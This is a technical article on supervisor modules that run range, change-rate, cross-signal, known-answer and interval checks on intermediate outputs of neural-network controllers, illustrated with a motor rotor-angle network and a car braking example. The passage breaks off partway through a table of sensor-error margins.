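# Range and expected-value checks on the intermediate outputs of learned controllers

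## What is checked, and why a learned controller needs a supervisor

A range check on an intermediate output tests, while a control system is running, whether a value the system computes on the way to its command lies between two limits. An expected-value check tests whether such a value equals, or nearly equals, the value known to be right at that moment. Programmers have long used both in ordinary control software, but the checks matter more in a learned controller, where at least one part, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer. A separate module, the supervisor, runs the checks. When a check fails, the supervisor triggers a reaction, such as handing control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have been able to verify.

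### Controllers, plants and neural networks

A controller reads measurements and issues commands to make a physical system behave as its operators want. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Safety engineers often call it the "equipment under control", a term used in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged national adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 on AI and functional safety. The control system is separate from the equipment, according to a note in the report. In an electric drive, the plant is the motor and whatever it turns. The controller measures the currents in the windings, calculates a voltage and applies it, thousands of times a second. Each command changes the state of the plant and therefore the next measurement, so an error in one cycle can return in the next.

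A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum x into max(0, x), so a positive sum stays unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the numbers 2 and −1, with weights 0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0.2. The sum is 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the activation is also 0.2. With a bias of −0.2, the sum would be −0.2 and the activation would be 0.

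For a whole layer the weights form a matrix W and the biases a vector b. A network with input v and two hidden layers then computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁v + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), y = W₃h₂ + b₃.

The layers h₁ and h₂ are "hidden" because in normal use nothing outside the network reads them. Without the activation function, the three steps would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relations between input and output.

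Training sets the weights and biases. In the simplest case, the developers collect many inputs and the outputs they want for them, define a loss function that measures how far the network's outputs are from those, such as the mean squared error, and run an optimisation program that changes all the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for good results in trial runs instead of a list of wanted outputs. No one chooses the individual weights in either case.

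### Why nobody can review the network line by line

In ordinary safety software, a requirement such as "cut the current if the winding is hotter than 150 °C" becomes a few lines of code. A reviewer can find those lines, compare them with the requirement and test them. A trained network has no such lines. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function take the place of a formal specification. The examples only imply what the network should do, so a reviewer cannot trace a piece of its behaviour to an individual statement.

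A reviewer can read the code that executes the network, but it consists mostly of matrix multiplications and is the same for a good network and a bad one. The classification in TR 5469 reflects this difference between the code and the network. The underlying software libraries fall into a class that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. The deep-learning model more likely falls into a class where existing standards cover only part of the need, or into one where no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

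Learning itself creates two further difficulties. The first is that protective measures are hard to verify separately. Safety engineers normally design them not to interfere with one another and then verify each one alone, but if developers add training examples to teach a network about one danger, the new weights may also alter how it handles another. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats this as a verification problem in its own right. The second difficulty is that covering the code in tests does not cover the network's behavior. The structure of ordinary software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, so tests that exercise every branch also exercise most of the cases that matter. Most data-driven software lacks this correspondence, so a test can run every line of the code that executes a network and exercise only a tiny part of what the network may do.

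TR 5469 therefore favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure without loss of safety over improving the quality of the AI alone. A supervisor is one way to build such an architecture. It moves the review from the network, where review hardly works, to a small module that engineers can specify and read. This helps only if someone can write down which values are safe without relying on the network.

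### Signals with a meaning and activations without one

An intermediate output is any value that a learned controller computes between receiving the raw input and issuing the final command. The raw input might be a camera image or a set of measured currents, and the final command might be a voltage or a steering angle. The condition just mentioned sharply separates intermediate outputs into two kinds.

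Some intermediate outputs are signals with a physical meaning that one part of the controller passes to another. For example, a network may estimate a motor's rotor angle from measured currents, and a conventional program may then use that angle to set the voltages. In a vehicle, one part may output a waypoint (the next position to steer towards) or a "path clear" flag. Such values have units and a reference frame, and an engineer can state which are possible or dangerous before anyone trains a network.

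Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that assurance should be applied to signals of this kind, because requirements such as collision avoidance concern objects, distances and changes over time, not pixels or the features inside a network. They want each interface between a learned part and the rest of the system to state its units, coordinate system, time of validity and uncertainty, along with the admissible domain of its outputs. They also want the learned part to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. The paper is about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers now build into vehicles and drones, but its reasons for exposing intermediate values apply just as well to a small network in a motor drive. It sets out a research agenda and does not measure how much safety exposing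 those values brings.

Hidden-layer activations, by contrast, have no physical unit, and their size is partly an accident of training. If we double a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles, because max(0, 2x) = 2 · max(0, x), but the next layer receives the same input as before. The two networks steer the vehicle identically, yet a limit of 3.0 that suits the original neuron would cause needless alarms in the rescaled one. Limits on activations therefore cannot be derived from an analysis of the vehicle. They have to come from data or from a proof about one particular set of weights, and they are no longer valid after retraining.

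A failed check on an activation is also weaker evidence of a fault. An estimated rotor angle of 400° is wrong if the signal is defined from 0° to 360°, but an activation outside its usual range indicates only that the network is in a condition its developers did not see during training, which may or may not be dangerous. Evidence that one layer is behaving safely does not extend to the others. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that explanations drawn from the middle layers of a deep network cannot by themselves justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes elsewhere in the network may invalidate them.

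Some controllers, such as a single network that turns camera images directly into steering angles, have no intermediate outputs except hidden activations, which have no assigned meaning. Developers who want physically meaningful checks then have to divide the network into parts or train it to produce extra outputs, such as the "path clear" flag. Adding an output is easier but gives weaker protection. A check protects the plant only to the extent that the command depends on the checked signal, so if the network doesn't use the flag to compute the steering angle, the flag can be right while the steering is wrong.

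Checking only the raw input and the final command can miss errors in between. Checks on the raw input are useful against a broken sensor but do little against an unfamiliar scene, because every pixel of an image can lie between 0 and 255 even if the image shows something that no training example resembled. TR 5469 rates simple boundaries on inputs as unlikely to find gaps in the training data, especially when the input has many dimensions. A check on the final command is indispensable because it works whatever the cause of the error. But a fixed limit that allows a steering angle of 5° to the left in a bend, where it is correct, also allows it beside a parked lorry, where it may be fatal. A check on the estimate behind the command may find the error earlier and show where it arose. For conventional systems, the first edition of part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional-safety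 standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) similarly recommends diagnosing faults at the smallest subsystem, because smaller subsystems allow a more detailed diagnosis.

### The check as a membership test

All these checks have one form. Let z be an intermediate output and let x now stand for the state of the system, meaning the plant and whatever in its surroundings matters, such as speed and the distance to an obstacle. The supervisor accepts z if and only if

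z ∈ S(x).

S(x) is the safe domain, the set of values acceptable in state x. Before operation, engineers fix the rule S that assigns a set to every state. The set itself may change from one moment to the next as the state changes.

In a range check, the safe domain S(x) is an interval [l(x), u(x)]. If neither limit depends on the state, the supervisor only has to compare the value with two stored numbers. For a vector, such as the activations of a layer, the safe domain can be a box with one interval for each component, and the supervisor accepts the vector only if every component lies in its interval.

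The same definition covers boolean values. If the state determines the right answer, S(x) is either {true} or {false}, and the check is a test of equality. For the "path clear" flag, consider a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If a radar that is independent of the network measures an obstacle in the lane 30 metres ahead, then S(x) = {false}, and a network that reports a clear path fails the check. If the radar finds nothing within 80 metres, the designers may set S(x) = {true, false}, so that either answer passes, because the network may have detected something that the radar missed and a needless "not clear" only delays the car. For a number with a known right value e(x), a tolerance ε turns the expected-value check back into an interval check, from e(x) − ε to e(x) + ε.

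The definition does not specify how the supervisor knows x. The supervisor never knows x exactly and has to use an estimate from sensors. If that estimate comes from the network under test, a single error can shift z and S(x) together so that the check passes. A wrong output can also pass because it is within the allowed range. For example, if the rotor is at 50° and the network estimates 30°, the estimate is still between 0° and 360°. IEC describes an older device with the same limited aim, the "safety bag", an external monitor on an independent computer that checks only that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct.

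Offline verification tries to prove in advance that z stays in the safe domain for every input from some defined set, whereas the run-time membership test checks only whether the present z is in S(x) for the present x. A successful proof rules out dangerous values before the system starts, while the test detects one only once it exists, when there may be little time to react. However, the test takes little computation whatever the size of the network, and it needs no assumption about which inputs will occur. Proofs need such an assumption and become hard as networks grow. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 rates formal verification as possible to some level, but hardly possible for a whole AI system.

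### From assertions in programs to the supervision of AI

The test z ∈ S(x) derives from the assertion, a statement about a program's variables that is true whenever the program is working properly. In *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, Rosenblum (1995) described assertions embedded in code as a potentially powerful way to detect software faults automatically at run time, even in production versions. He also noted that few programmers used them, partly because the existing tools fitted badly into their working environments.

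The 2000 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508-7 describes the idea more formally as "failure assertion programming", a way to detect remaining software design faults during execution. The program tests a pre-condition before a sequence of statements and a post-condition after it, and reports an error if either fails. In the motor drive, the pre-condition might be that the measured currents lie within the sensors' range. The network then computes the rotor angle, and the post-condition might be that this angle differs from the previous one by no more than the rotor can turn in one cycle. The network's post-condition is also a pre-condition for the program that uses the angle next, so the boundary between the two is a natural place for the check.

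The same volume's entry on defensive programming recommends range checks on variables in general and plausibility checks on input variables and on "intermediate variables with physical significance". That phrase does not cover hidden activations. The technique has stayed in use for conventional software. IEC (2010) is the second edition of part 7, and IEC (2025), a technical report on object-oriented software, still covers pre-conditions, post-conditions and invariants as contracts between modules.

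An annex of TR 5469 comments on whether each software measure in IEC 61508 suits AI elements. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the entry on failure assertion programming is a single sentence that says roughly that the technique is possible for AI too and cites a workshop paper on "model assertions". The entry allows the technique but gives no evidence of how well it works.

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) define a model assertion as an arbitrary function over a model's input and output that indicates when an error may be occurring. One of their examples triggers if an object in a video rapidly changes its class. Another example, from the related workshop abstract *Debugging Machine Learning via Model Assertions*, is that cars should not vanish and reappear in successive frames. Both fit the membership test if the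 state x includes the preceding frames. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* (2019) gives an example of a traditional assertion, that an array is not empty. If that assertion fails, the program has a fault. A failed model assertion is only grounds for suspicion, because a car that vanishes for one frame may have passed behind a lorry. The supervisor's designers therefore have to decide how much suspicion justifies a reaction.

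Model assertions check only a model's inputs and outputs. In a controller made of several parts, the output of one learned part is an intermediate output of the whole, so these assertions cover intermediate signals that have a physical meaning. TR 5469 discusses hidden activations in a separate passage. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists the detection of abnormal inputs, outputs or internal states among the means of recognising a possible failure, and gives the strength of neuron activation as an example of an internal state. The monitor may itself be a learned model, in which case its developers have to consider how independent it is of the network it monitors. The passage also cautions that developers can treat activation strength as a measure of the network's confidence only after careful calibration, because classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

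TR 5469 describes a "supervisory module" that can hold an AI system within a predefined safe envelope. The envelope is a subset of the actions open to the system, so the passage concerns the final command. A check on intermediate outputs applies the same idea earlier in the computation and faces the same difficulties. Limits that are too simple restrict the network so much that it behaves like the limiter, which leaves little reason to train it. Limits computed from the controller's input alone are usually unsuitable for a plant with dynamics, because what is unsafe depends on the plant's state, and a heavy vehicle or a spinning rotor does not respond at once to a new command. For such plants, TR 5469 refers to methods from control theory that compute an invariant set, a set of states within which some permitted control action can always keep the system.

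## The forms a check can take, from fixed limits to expected boolean values

The rule z ∈ S(x) does not specify how engineers should write the safe domain. AUTOSAR, a partnership of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, publishes a shared software architecture for cars. Its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024) groups the common forms of check for ordinary vehicle software under the name "plausibility checks". It defines a plausibility check as a condition on one or more variables that a program can test at run time. The condition may require a single value to lie in a range or stay close to the previous value, or it may compare several values that are related through physics or redundant sensors. Programmers can write it as a simple if-statement that runs in predictable time and uses little memory.

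AUTOSAR intends these checks for random external faults, such as a failing sensor. It leaves design errors to the development process, although it notes that they can produce the same wrong values. When a network gives a wrong output for an unfamiliar input, its error is closer to a design error than to a breakdown. The long use of these checks in cars is therefore only indirect evidence of what they can do for a learned controller.

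### A network that estimates a rotor angle

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a motor drive from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS that can illustrate all the forms of check. The drive uses field-oriented control, which sets the winding currents relative to the rotor's magnetic field and so needs the rotor angle θ in every cycle. A position sensor normally supplies this angle, but at higher speeds the drive uses a neural network instead, to save cost and space. The network receives the motor's currents and voltages and outputs two numbers, s and c, which estimate sin θ and cos θ. A conventional program can then compute the angle from them. Sine and cosine are easier to learn than the angle itself because they do not jump when the rotor passes from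 360° to 0°.

Scholz and colleagues tested how exact the estimate has to be by adding constant errors and noise to the angle in simulation and watching the motor's speed. They allowed a speed deviation of 2% and a persistence of 10 milliseconds. At loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton metres, constant errors from −10° to −5° met their threshold of 99.5% acceptable results, as did noise with a variance below 0.001, but they chose a tolerance of ±3° to keep a margin. Their test motor runs at 6,000 revolutions per minute, and they do not present it as equivalent to a full automotive drive.

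Scholz and colleagues recommend "system-level sanity checks" for some faults but do not define any. An engineer could derive such checks from their figures by also assuming a control cycle of 100 microseconds and a motor with one pole pair, in which the magnetic field turns once for each turn of the shaft.

### Fixed limits

The simplest form is a range check with constant limits:

l ≤ z ≤ u.

A true sine or cosine lies between −1 and 1, and the 3° tolerance widens this range slightly. Rotating a vector of length 1 by 3° moves its tip by 2 · sin 1.5° ≈ 0.052, so a supervisor can accept a sine output s and a cosine output c between −1.052 and 1.052. This check catches gross arithmetic errors, such as s = 7, but it also accepts impossible combinations, such as s = 0.1 with c = 0.1, which are not the sine and cosine of any angle.

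A range check on the length of the vector, its norm, closes this gap. Since sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, the norm r = √(s² + c²) should be 1. An output within 0.052 of the true vector has a norm within 0.052 of 1, which gives the check

0.948 ≤ r ≤ 1.052.

The supervisor can avoid the square root by testing whether s² + c² lies between 0.899 and 1.107.

The norm check works well against one typical weakness of networks. If very similar inputs occur in training with two different angles, a network trained to minimise the mean squared error tends to output the average of the two vectors. For 20° and 80°, the average points to 50° and has a norm of cos 30° ≈ 0.866, so the supervisor rejects it. For 20° and 50°, the average points to 35° and has a norm of cos 15° ≈ 0.966, so it passes even though it is 15° away from both angles. The check can also reject a correct angle, because halving both outputs halves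 the norm without changing the angle.

### Limits on the change per cycle

A second form uses the previous value as well:

|zₖ − zₖ₋₁| ≤ Δ.

AUTOSAR gives the example of a vehicle speed that cannot change by more than a certain amount within a given time. At 6,000 rpm, the rotor turns 36,000° per second, or 3.6° in a 100-microsecond cycle. Two successive estimates may each be wrong by 3° in opposite directions, so the largest acceptable change is 3.6° + 3° + 3° = 9.6°. The program has to measure the difference around the circle, so that a step from 358° to 2° counts as 4°.

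This limit depends on the motor and the timing. With four pole pairs, the magnetic angle turns four times as fast as the shaft, or 14.4° per cycle, so a limit of 9.6° would reject correct estimates. AUTOSAR warns that undocumented or outdated checks left in production code are a risk. A change limit becomes outdated whenever someone alters the cycle time.

An upper limit on the change per cycle can miss errors that build up gradually. Suppose the rotor turns 3.6° per cycle and the estimate advances by 9.6°. Every step passes, yet after 15 cycles, or 1.5 milliseconds, the estimate is 90° off and the motor produces almost none of the intended torque. A frozen estimate also passes, because its change of zero is below any upper limit. If the supervisor has a separate speed measurement, it can check the change over several cycles. At a steady 6,000 rpm, the rotor turns 36° in ten cycles, so the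 estimate should advance by 30° to 42°, a range that excludes both the frozen estimate and the fast one.

A sudden jump to a wrong angle fails a check on the difference between consecutive estimates only once. If the estimate jumps by 30° and then moves on with the rotor, the next difference is again 3.6°. The supervisor therefore has to record the failure, for instance with a counter, or compare each new estimate with the last accepted one and widen the limit for each cycle since then.

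### Relations between signals

Now suppose that the estimate is always 10° too large, more than three times the tolerance. The norm is still 1, because sin²(θ + 10°) + cos²(θ + 10°) = 1 for every θ. The change per cycle is also correct, because the offset cancels:

(θₖ + 10°) − (θₖ₋₁ + 10°) = θₖ − θₖ₋₁.

Both checks pass for ever, however tight their limits. The supervisor needs another signal w from which it can calculate what the estimate should be:

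|z − g(w)| ≤ ε.

To detect an offset in the measured rotor angle, the second signal has to depend on the absolute angle. AUTOSAR mentions the relation between engine speed, vehicle speed and gear ratio. A similar comparison could confirm the rotor's speed, but it would miss the offset because an offset doesn't change the speed.

In a permanent-magnet motor, the voltage that the turning magnets induce in the windings has this property. In the two-dimensional form that the controller already uses, it is approximately

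e = (−ωψ sin θ, ωψ cos θ),

where ω is the angular speed and ψ the strength of the magnetic flux. The supervisor can estimate e by subtracting the losses from resistance and inductance from the applied voltage. It then calculates

d = e₁c + e₂s.

For an estimate with angle θ̂ and norm 1, this equals ωψ · sin(θ̂ − θ). It is zero for a correct angle, 0.052 · ωψ for an error of 3° and 0.174 · ωψ for an error of 10°, so a limit a little above 0.052 · ωψ exposes the offset. An error of 180° would give zero too, so the supervisor also checks that e₂c − e₁s, which equals ωψ · cos(θ̂ − θ), is positive.

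This relation uses the same currents and voltages as the network, so a faulty current sensor may cause errors in both. A magnetic switch that sends a pulse once per turn, at a known shaft angle θ₀, is more independent. The next estimate may come up to one cycle after the pulse, and the rotor turns up to 3.6° in that time, so the supervisor accepts estimates from θ₀ − 3° to θ₀ + 6.6°. An offset of 10° in either direction falls outside this range. However, this check runs only once every 10 milliseconds instead of every cycle, and it adds a small sensor to a design meant to do without one.

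A disagreement between two signals shows that something is wrong but not which signal is at fault. AUTOSAR notes that further plausibility checks can sometimes settle this, and that a vote among three or more sources can identify a single wrong one. Not every disagreement is dangerous. In simulations by Scholz and colleagues, the lightly loaded motor tolerated an offset of −10°, so a 3° limit would have raised a false alarm.

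### Perturbation tests on the motor network

Faulty inputs can cause such errors, and the white paper tested seven kinds. To pass, at least 95% of the estimates had to stay within 3° of the true angle. The estimates still met this criterion after the inputs were multiplied by factors from 0.95 to 1.05 (a gain error), and after random noise was added of the size that current sensors typically produce. Adding a constant to the inputs (a bias) could make them fail, as could delaying the currents or voltages by up to eight time steps, although Scholz and colleagues consider such long delays untypical of real systems.

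The network also passed with short disturbances, inputs set to zero for up to four steps, and inputs frozen for up to eight steps. However, these three faults affected only about 1% of the data, so the network could have met the 95% criterion even if every affected sample gave a wrong angle.

Scholz and colleagues then tried four detectors that compare the network's inputs with its training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, accounting for correlations, and the diagonal distance is a variant that needs less computation. Kernel density estimation (KDE) and histogram-based outlier scores (HBOS) estimate how common similar inputs were in training. The table gives the approximate share of samples that each detector flagged at the strongest perturbation.

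| Perturbation of the inputs | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Gain | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Random noise | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Short, omitted or frozen inputs | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

No detector sufficed alone. The best one missed about a third of the samples with the strongest bias. The more sensitive ones also reacted to harmless conditions. At small loads, where there should have been few alarms, KDE could flag nearly 75% of samples and HBOS nearly 90%. It is unclear what counts as success for gain errors, because the white paper lists them both among the faults that the network withstands and among those that degrade it. The results may also overstate how well the detectors work, since Scholz and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for each kind of perturbation, and the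 kind isn't known in advance in operation. They conclude that developers should combine input detectors with other checks, and name gain, bias and time shift as candidates for sanity checks at system level. One such check would test the estimate's relation to an independent angle signal. Because it tests the estimate itself, it works regardless of what disturbed the input.

### Expected booleans and implications

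A boolean output z passes the check if z = e(x), where e(x) is the value required in state x. For example, the motor controller could have a flag a that is true while it uses the network's angle. Scholz and colleagues intend the network for "higher speeds" but give no lower limit, so we assume a permitted band from 1,000 to 6,000 rpm. At a standstill, a should be false. If it is true, the controller is using the network outside its intended conditions, and no range check on the angle would detect this.

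Inside the band, equality may ask too much. At 3,000 rpm the controller may have good reason to ignore the network, for instance because an earlier check failed and a conventional estimator has taken over. The designers only want to forbid use outside the band. That is an implication between a flag and a number:

a ⇒ 1,000 ≤ n ≤ 6,000,

where n is the speed in rpm. An implication fails only if its left side is true and its right side false. In code it becomes "accept if a is false or n lies in the band".

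The implication passes whenever a is false, so it cannot detect a flag that is stuck at false. That fault may not affect safety, but it leaves the controller permanently without the network, and only the equality check would detect it. Both forms also need a speed n that does not come from the network. Suppose the shaft turns at 500 rpm, or 0.3° per cycle, while the network's estimate advances by 1.8° per cycle. If the program calculates the speed from this estimate, it gets 3,000 rpm. The implication then passes, and the 1.8° step is also within the change limit of 9.6°.

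### Known-answer tests

All the forms so far judge the value that the network computes for the present input. A known-answer test feeds the network f a stored input v* and compares the result with a stored output y*:

|f(v*) − y*| ≤ ε.

The nearest equivalent in AUTOSAR's list of plausibility checks is a pair of modules that test the processor core and the flash memory and compare the results with known good signatures. For the rotor network, developers could store one set of currents and voltages together with the s and c that the released network computed from them. They should store these values even if the resulting angle is 1° off the true one, because the test checks whether the device still computes what it computed at release.

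The tolerance ε can be zero if y* comes from the same integer program on the same processor. If y* comes from the original model on a desktop computer, ε must be larger, because converting the model for the small processor changes the results slightly. Scholz and colleagues allowed 1° for all conversion steps together, which corresponds to a vector error of about 0.017. After conversion to fixed-point numbers, more than 95% of the errors lay within ±0.005. They also propose a limit of 0.005 on the mean squared error, which is much looser because it corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.07. The measured mean squared error, 0.0000029, is within both limits.

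A known-answer test can detect corrupted weights or a defective arithmetic unit, but not poor training, because a badly trained network repeats the same errors on every run. It can also miss damage that does not affect the output for the stored input. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for v*, a corrupted weight on one of its outgoing connections does not change the result, so developers need several stored inputs that together activate every neuron. The test also cannot detect a brief hardware error that starts and ends between two runs.

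### Coding errors that disable a check

A correct formula can still become a useless check in code. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as 0/0. It can arise in the motor program if s and c are both zero and the program divides them by their norm to make the length exactly 1. Comparisons of size with NaN are always false, so two versions of the norm check that look equivalent behave differently:

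| Norm r | "Reject if r < 0.948 or r > 1.052" | "Accept if r ≥ 0.948 and r ≤ 1.052" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | passes | passes |
| 1.20 | rejected | rejected |
| NaN | passes | rejected |

A range check that rejects a value if it is below the minimum or above the maximum lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false. For the same reason, a check that accepts a value only if it is at least the minimum and at most the maximum rejects NaN. Programmers should therefore specify what the supervisor accepts and have it reject everything else, including in change limits and expected-value checks. Some compiler settings for faster arithmetic undo this protection, because they let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs.

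NaN may also disappear before it reaches the check. If the program computes a ReLU as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0", a NaN becomes an ordinary zero because NaN > 0 is false. The final outputs are then finite but wrong, and only a check before the ReLU can detect the NaN.

Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point. A 16-bit number with 14 fractional bits covers the range from −2 to just below 2, and a result outside it may wrap around, shifting by 4. For example, the outputs s = 1.8 and c = 1.33 are badly wrong, but the sum of their squares, about 5.01, wraps to 1.01 and passes the norm check. The supervisor can prevent this by testing s and c separately first and calculating the sum with more bits. Saturating arithmetic, which stops at the largest representable number, would give almost 2, and the check would correctly reject the outputs.

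A similar fault can disable the change limit. Programs often store an angle as a 16-bit integer with 65,536 steps per turn, so that the number wraps around when the angle completes a turn. In this format, the limit of 9.6° is 1,747 steps. A jump of half a turn can give a difference of −32,768. Its absolute value does not fit, because the largest number the format can hold is 32,767. If the program keeps the result in 16 bits, the result typically remains −32,768, which is less than 1,747, so the largest possible jump passes the check.

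Errors in units can also go unnoticed. If the angles are in radians but the limit is still 9.6, the value in degrees, the check never fails, because a full turn is only 6.28 radians. The reverse mistake, a limit of 0.168 radians for angles in degrees, rejects every normal step at full speed, so developers will notice it on the first day. Tests with correct values reveal only the second mistake. To find the first, developers have to give the supervisor wrong values and confirm that it rejects them.

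### Values known only as a set

The network's outputs are exact numbers in memory, but the speed n comes from a sensor with some error. If the sensor reads 5,980 rpm and may be off by up to 50, the true speed is between 5,930 and 6,030 rpm, so it could be above or below the limit of 6,000. When a value is known only to lie in a set Z, the check accepts if Z is entirely inside the safe domain, rejects if Z is entirely outside it, and is undecided otherwise.

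The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor with the same three verdicts, "true", "false" and "?", where "?" means that the observations so far are inconclusive. Waiting for more measurements often helps, but not always. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026) examines sums in which a value counts less the further it is from the time in question. Values from before the monitor started remain unknown. If each step back multiplies the weight by r, these values can leave an uncertainty at time t of rᵗ⁺¹/(1 − r) times the width of the input range. For r = 0.5 and t = 3, that is an eighth of the width. If a limit lies within this uncertainty, a monitor that never gives a wrong verdict may have to stay undecided forever. A supervisor in a motor drive cannot wait that long, so its designers must decide in advance whether "undecided" counts as a pass or a failure.

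They can at least make it rarer by calculating with tighter sets. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* that plain interval arithmetic does not track where an error came from. If x lies in [2, 6], it gives x − x = [2, 6] − [2, 6] = [−4, 4], although the answer is zero. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead write x as 4 + 2ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1, so the two copies of ε cancel. Their error model separates a constant calibration error from a random error that is new in each measurement. If the 3° tolerance of the rotor estimate consisted of 2° constant and 1° random error, the constant part would cancel in the change per cycle, and the limit could fall from 9.6° to 3.6° + 1° + 1° = 5.6°. The same cancellation hides a constant offset of 10°.

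The monitor needs more memory as it runs, because each measurement adds an unknown. Together the unknowns describe a zonotope, the set of points we can reach from a centre by adding multiples, between −1 and 1, of several fixed vectors. To keep the calculation small, the monitor must occasionally replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested this on an industrial robot that calculates its position from noisy accelerations and must stay below a coordinate of 4. Enclosing the uncertainty in a box gave a false-positive rate of 6.57%, compared with 2.54% for the best zonotope method.

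Their check avoids the undecided result by raising an alarm if more than a chosen share p of the possible range lies beyond the limit. Suppose the limit is 4 and the exact range is 3.8 to 4.1, so that a third of the range lies beyond the limit. If the simplification widens the range to 3.7 to 4.2, the share rises to 40%. Widening both sides equally always moves the share towards one half. With p at 50% or less, the simplified calculation therefore raises every alarm that the exact one would, and with p at 50% or more it adds no new ones. The robot's monitor uses 1%. It can still miss a violation, because up to 1% of the range can lie beyond the limit without an alarm, and the true position may be there.

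In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) choose a simplification method each time one is needed. On a simulated robot arm, the best fixed method had a false-positive rate of 29.68%, while the switching methods' rates ranged from 1.76% to 5.08%. Picking the best method for only the current step gave 1.96%, which was most of the improvement. No variant missed a violation in about 700,000 monitored events. The construction guarantees this if sensor errors stay within their assumed bounds. Speed may be an obstacle in a motor drive. The arm's monitor ran ten times a second, and the methods that Finkbeiner and colleagues tested took up to 100 microseconds per event, which is the whole control cycle of the rotor example.

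An interval observer is a simpler way to get such sets. It runs two copies of the plant model, one for the lower bound of each state and one for the upper. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, extends the bounds through the neural network by multiplying each weight by the input limit that gives the lowest or highest result. For a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1, no bias, and inputs in [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], the weighted sum lies between 0.5 · 1 − 1 · 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 · 2 − 1 · 0 = 1. A state counts as safe if its whole interval lies in the safe set. Otherwise Lan calls its safety "undefined", because either the state is unsafe or the interval may just be too wide.

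Lan simulated a network that controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and added false offsets to the data that the leading vehicle transmits. The observer reported a fault if a value fell outside its predicted interval. It detected all three position errors, the smallest of which was 5 centimetres, and speed errors of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s, but missed a speed error of 0.09 m/s. It also missed all three acceleration errors, even one of −3 m/s², because the predicted interval always spanned −3 to 2 m/s², the vehicle's full range. In a further run, Lan treated a doubtful case as a failure, so the car braked as soon as the lower bound of the predicted distance fell to 5 metres. It braked three times and avoided a collision that happened without the alert.

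## Limits derived from the physical system and its hazards

The 3° limit on the rotor angle came from simulation. For a vehicle, engineers can often calculate a limit instead. They start with an accident on the road and use the laws of motion to work back to a signal inside the controller.

### From a hazard to a number

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Every T seconds, a neural network outputs a proposed acceleration a, which a conventional low-level controller turns into throttle or brake pressure. The proposed acceleration is therefore an intermediate output with a physical meaning.

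The hazard is a collision. The safety requirement is that the gap g between the car and the obstacle never falls below zero. This requirement doesn't mention a, so the engineers have to work out what a does to the gap. Once the low-level controller has received a, the network cannot correct it for up to T seconds. In that time a car with speed v covers vT + aT²/2 metres and reaches the speed v + aT. If it then brakes with deceleration b, it needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) metres to stop. The supervisor therefore accepts a if

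g ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The formula applies as long as the car is still moving at the end of the cycle. It is a special case of a condition that Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved for a car that follows another one. For v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, it gives these results:

| Proposed acceleration | Gap needed | Decision at a gap of 35 m |
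|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 36.0 m | reject |
| 0 m/s² | 35.3 m | reject |
| −6 m/s² (full braking) | 33.3 m | accept |

Solving the inequality for the acceleration *a* gives a range check. At a gap of 35 metres, the supervisor accepts accelerations from −6 to about −0.99 m/s².

The same calculation gives the tolerated error, which is how wrong the network can be before it violates the requirement. Suppose the right decision is to hold the speed, so a should be 0. At a gap just over 36 metres, the network can propose 2 m/s² too much and the car can still stop. At 35.3 metres, the tolerated error in that direction is zero.

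These figures assume that the supervisor has exact values for the gap and the speed. Prebet's model makes the same assumption, so engineers have to add a margin for sensor error. The margin has to allow for the dangerous errors, which are a true speed higher than the measured one and a true gap smaller than the measured one. The following table adds assumed errors one after another for a = 0.

| Added assumption | Measured gap needed |
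|---|---|
| None | 35.3 m |
| The speed may be 0.2 m/s higher than measured | 36.0 m |
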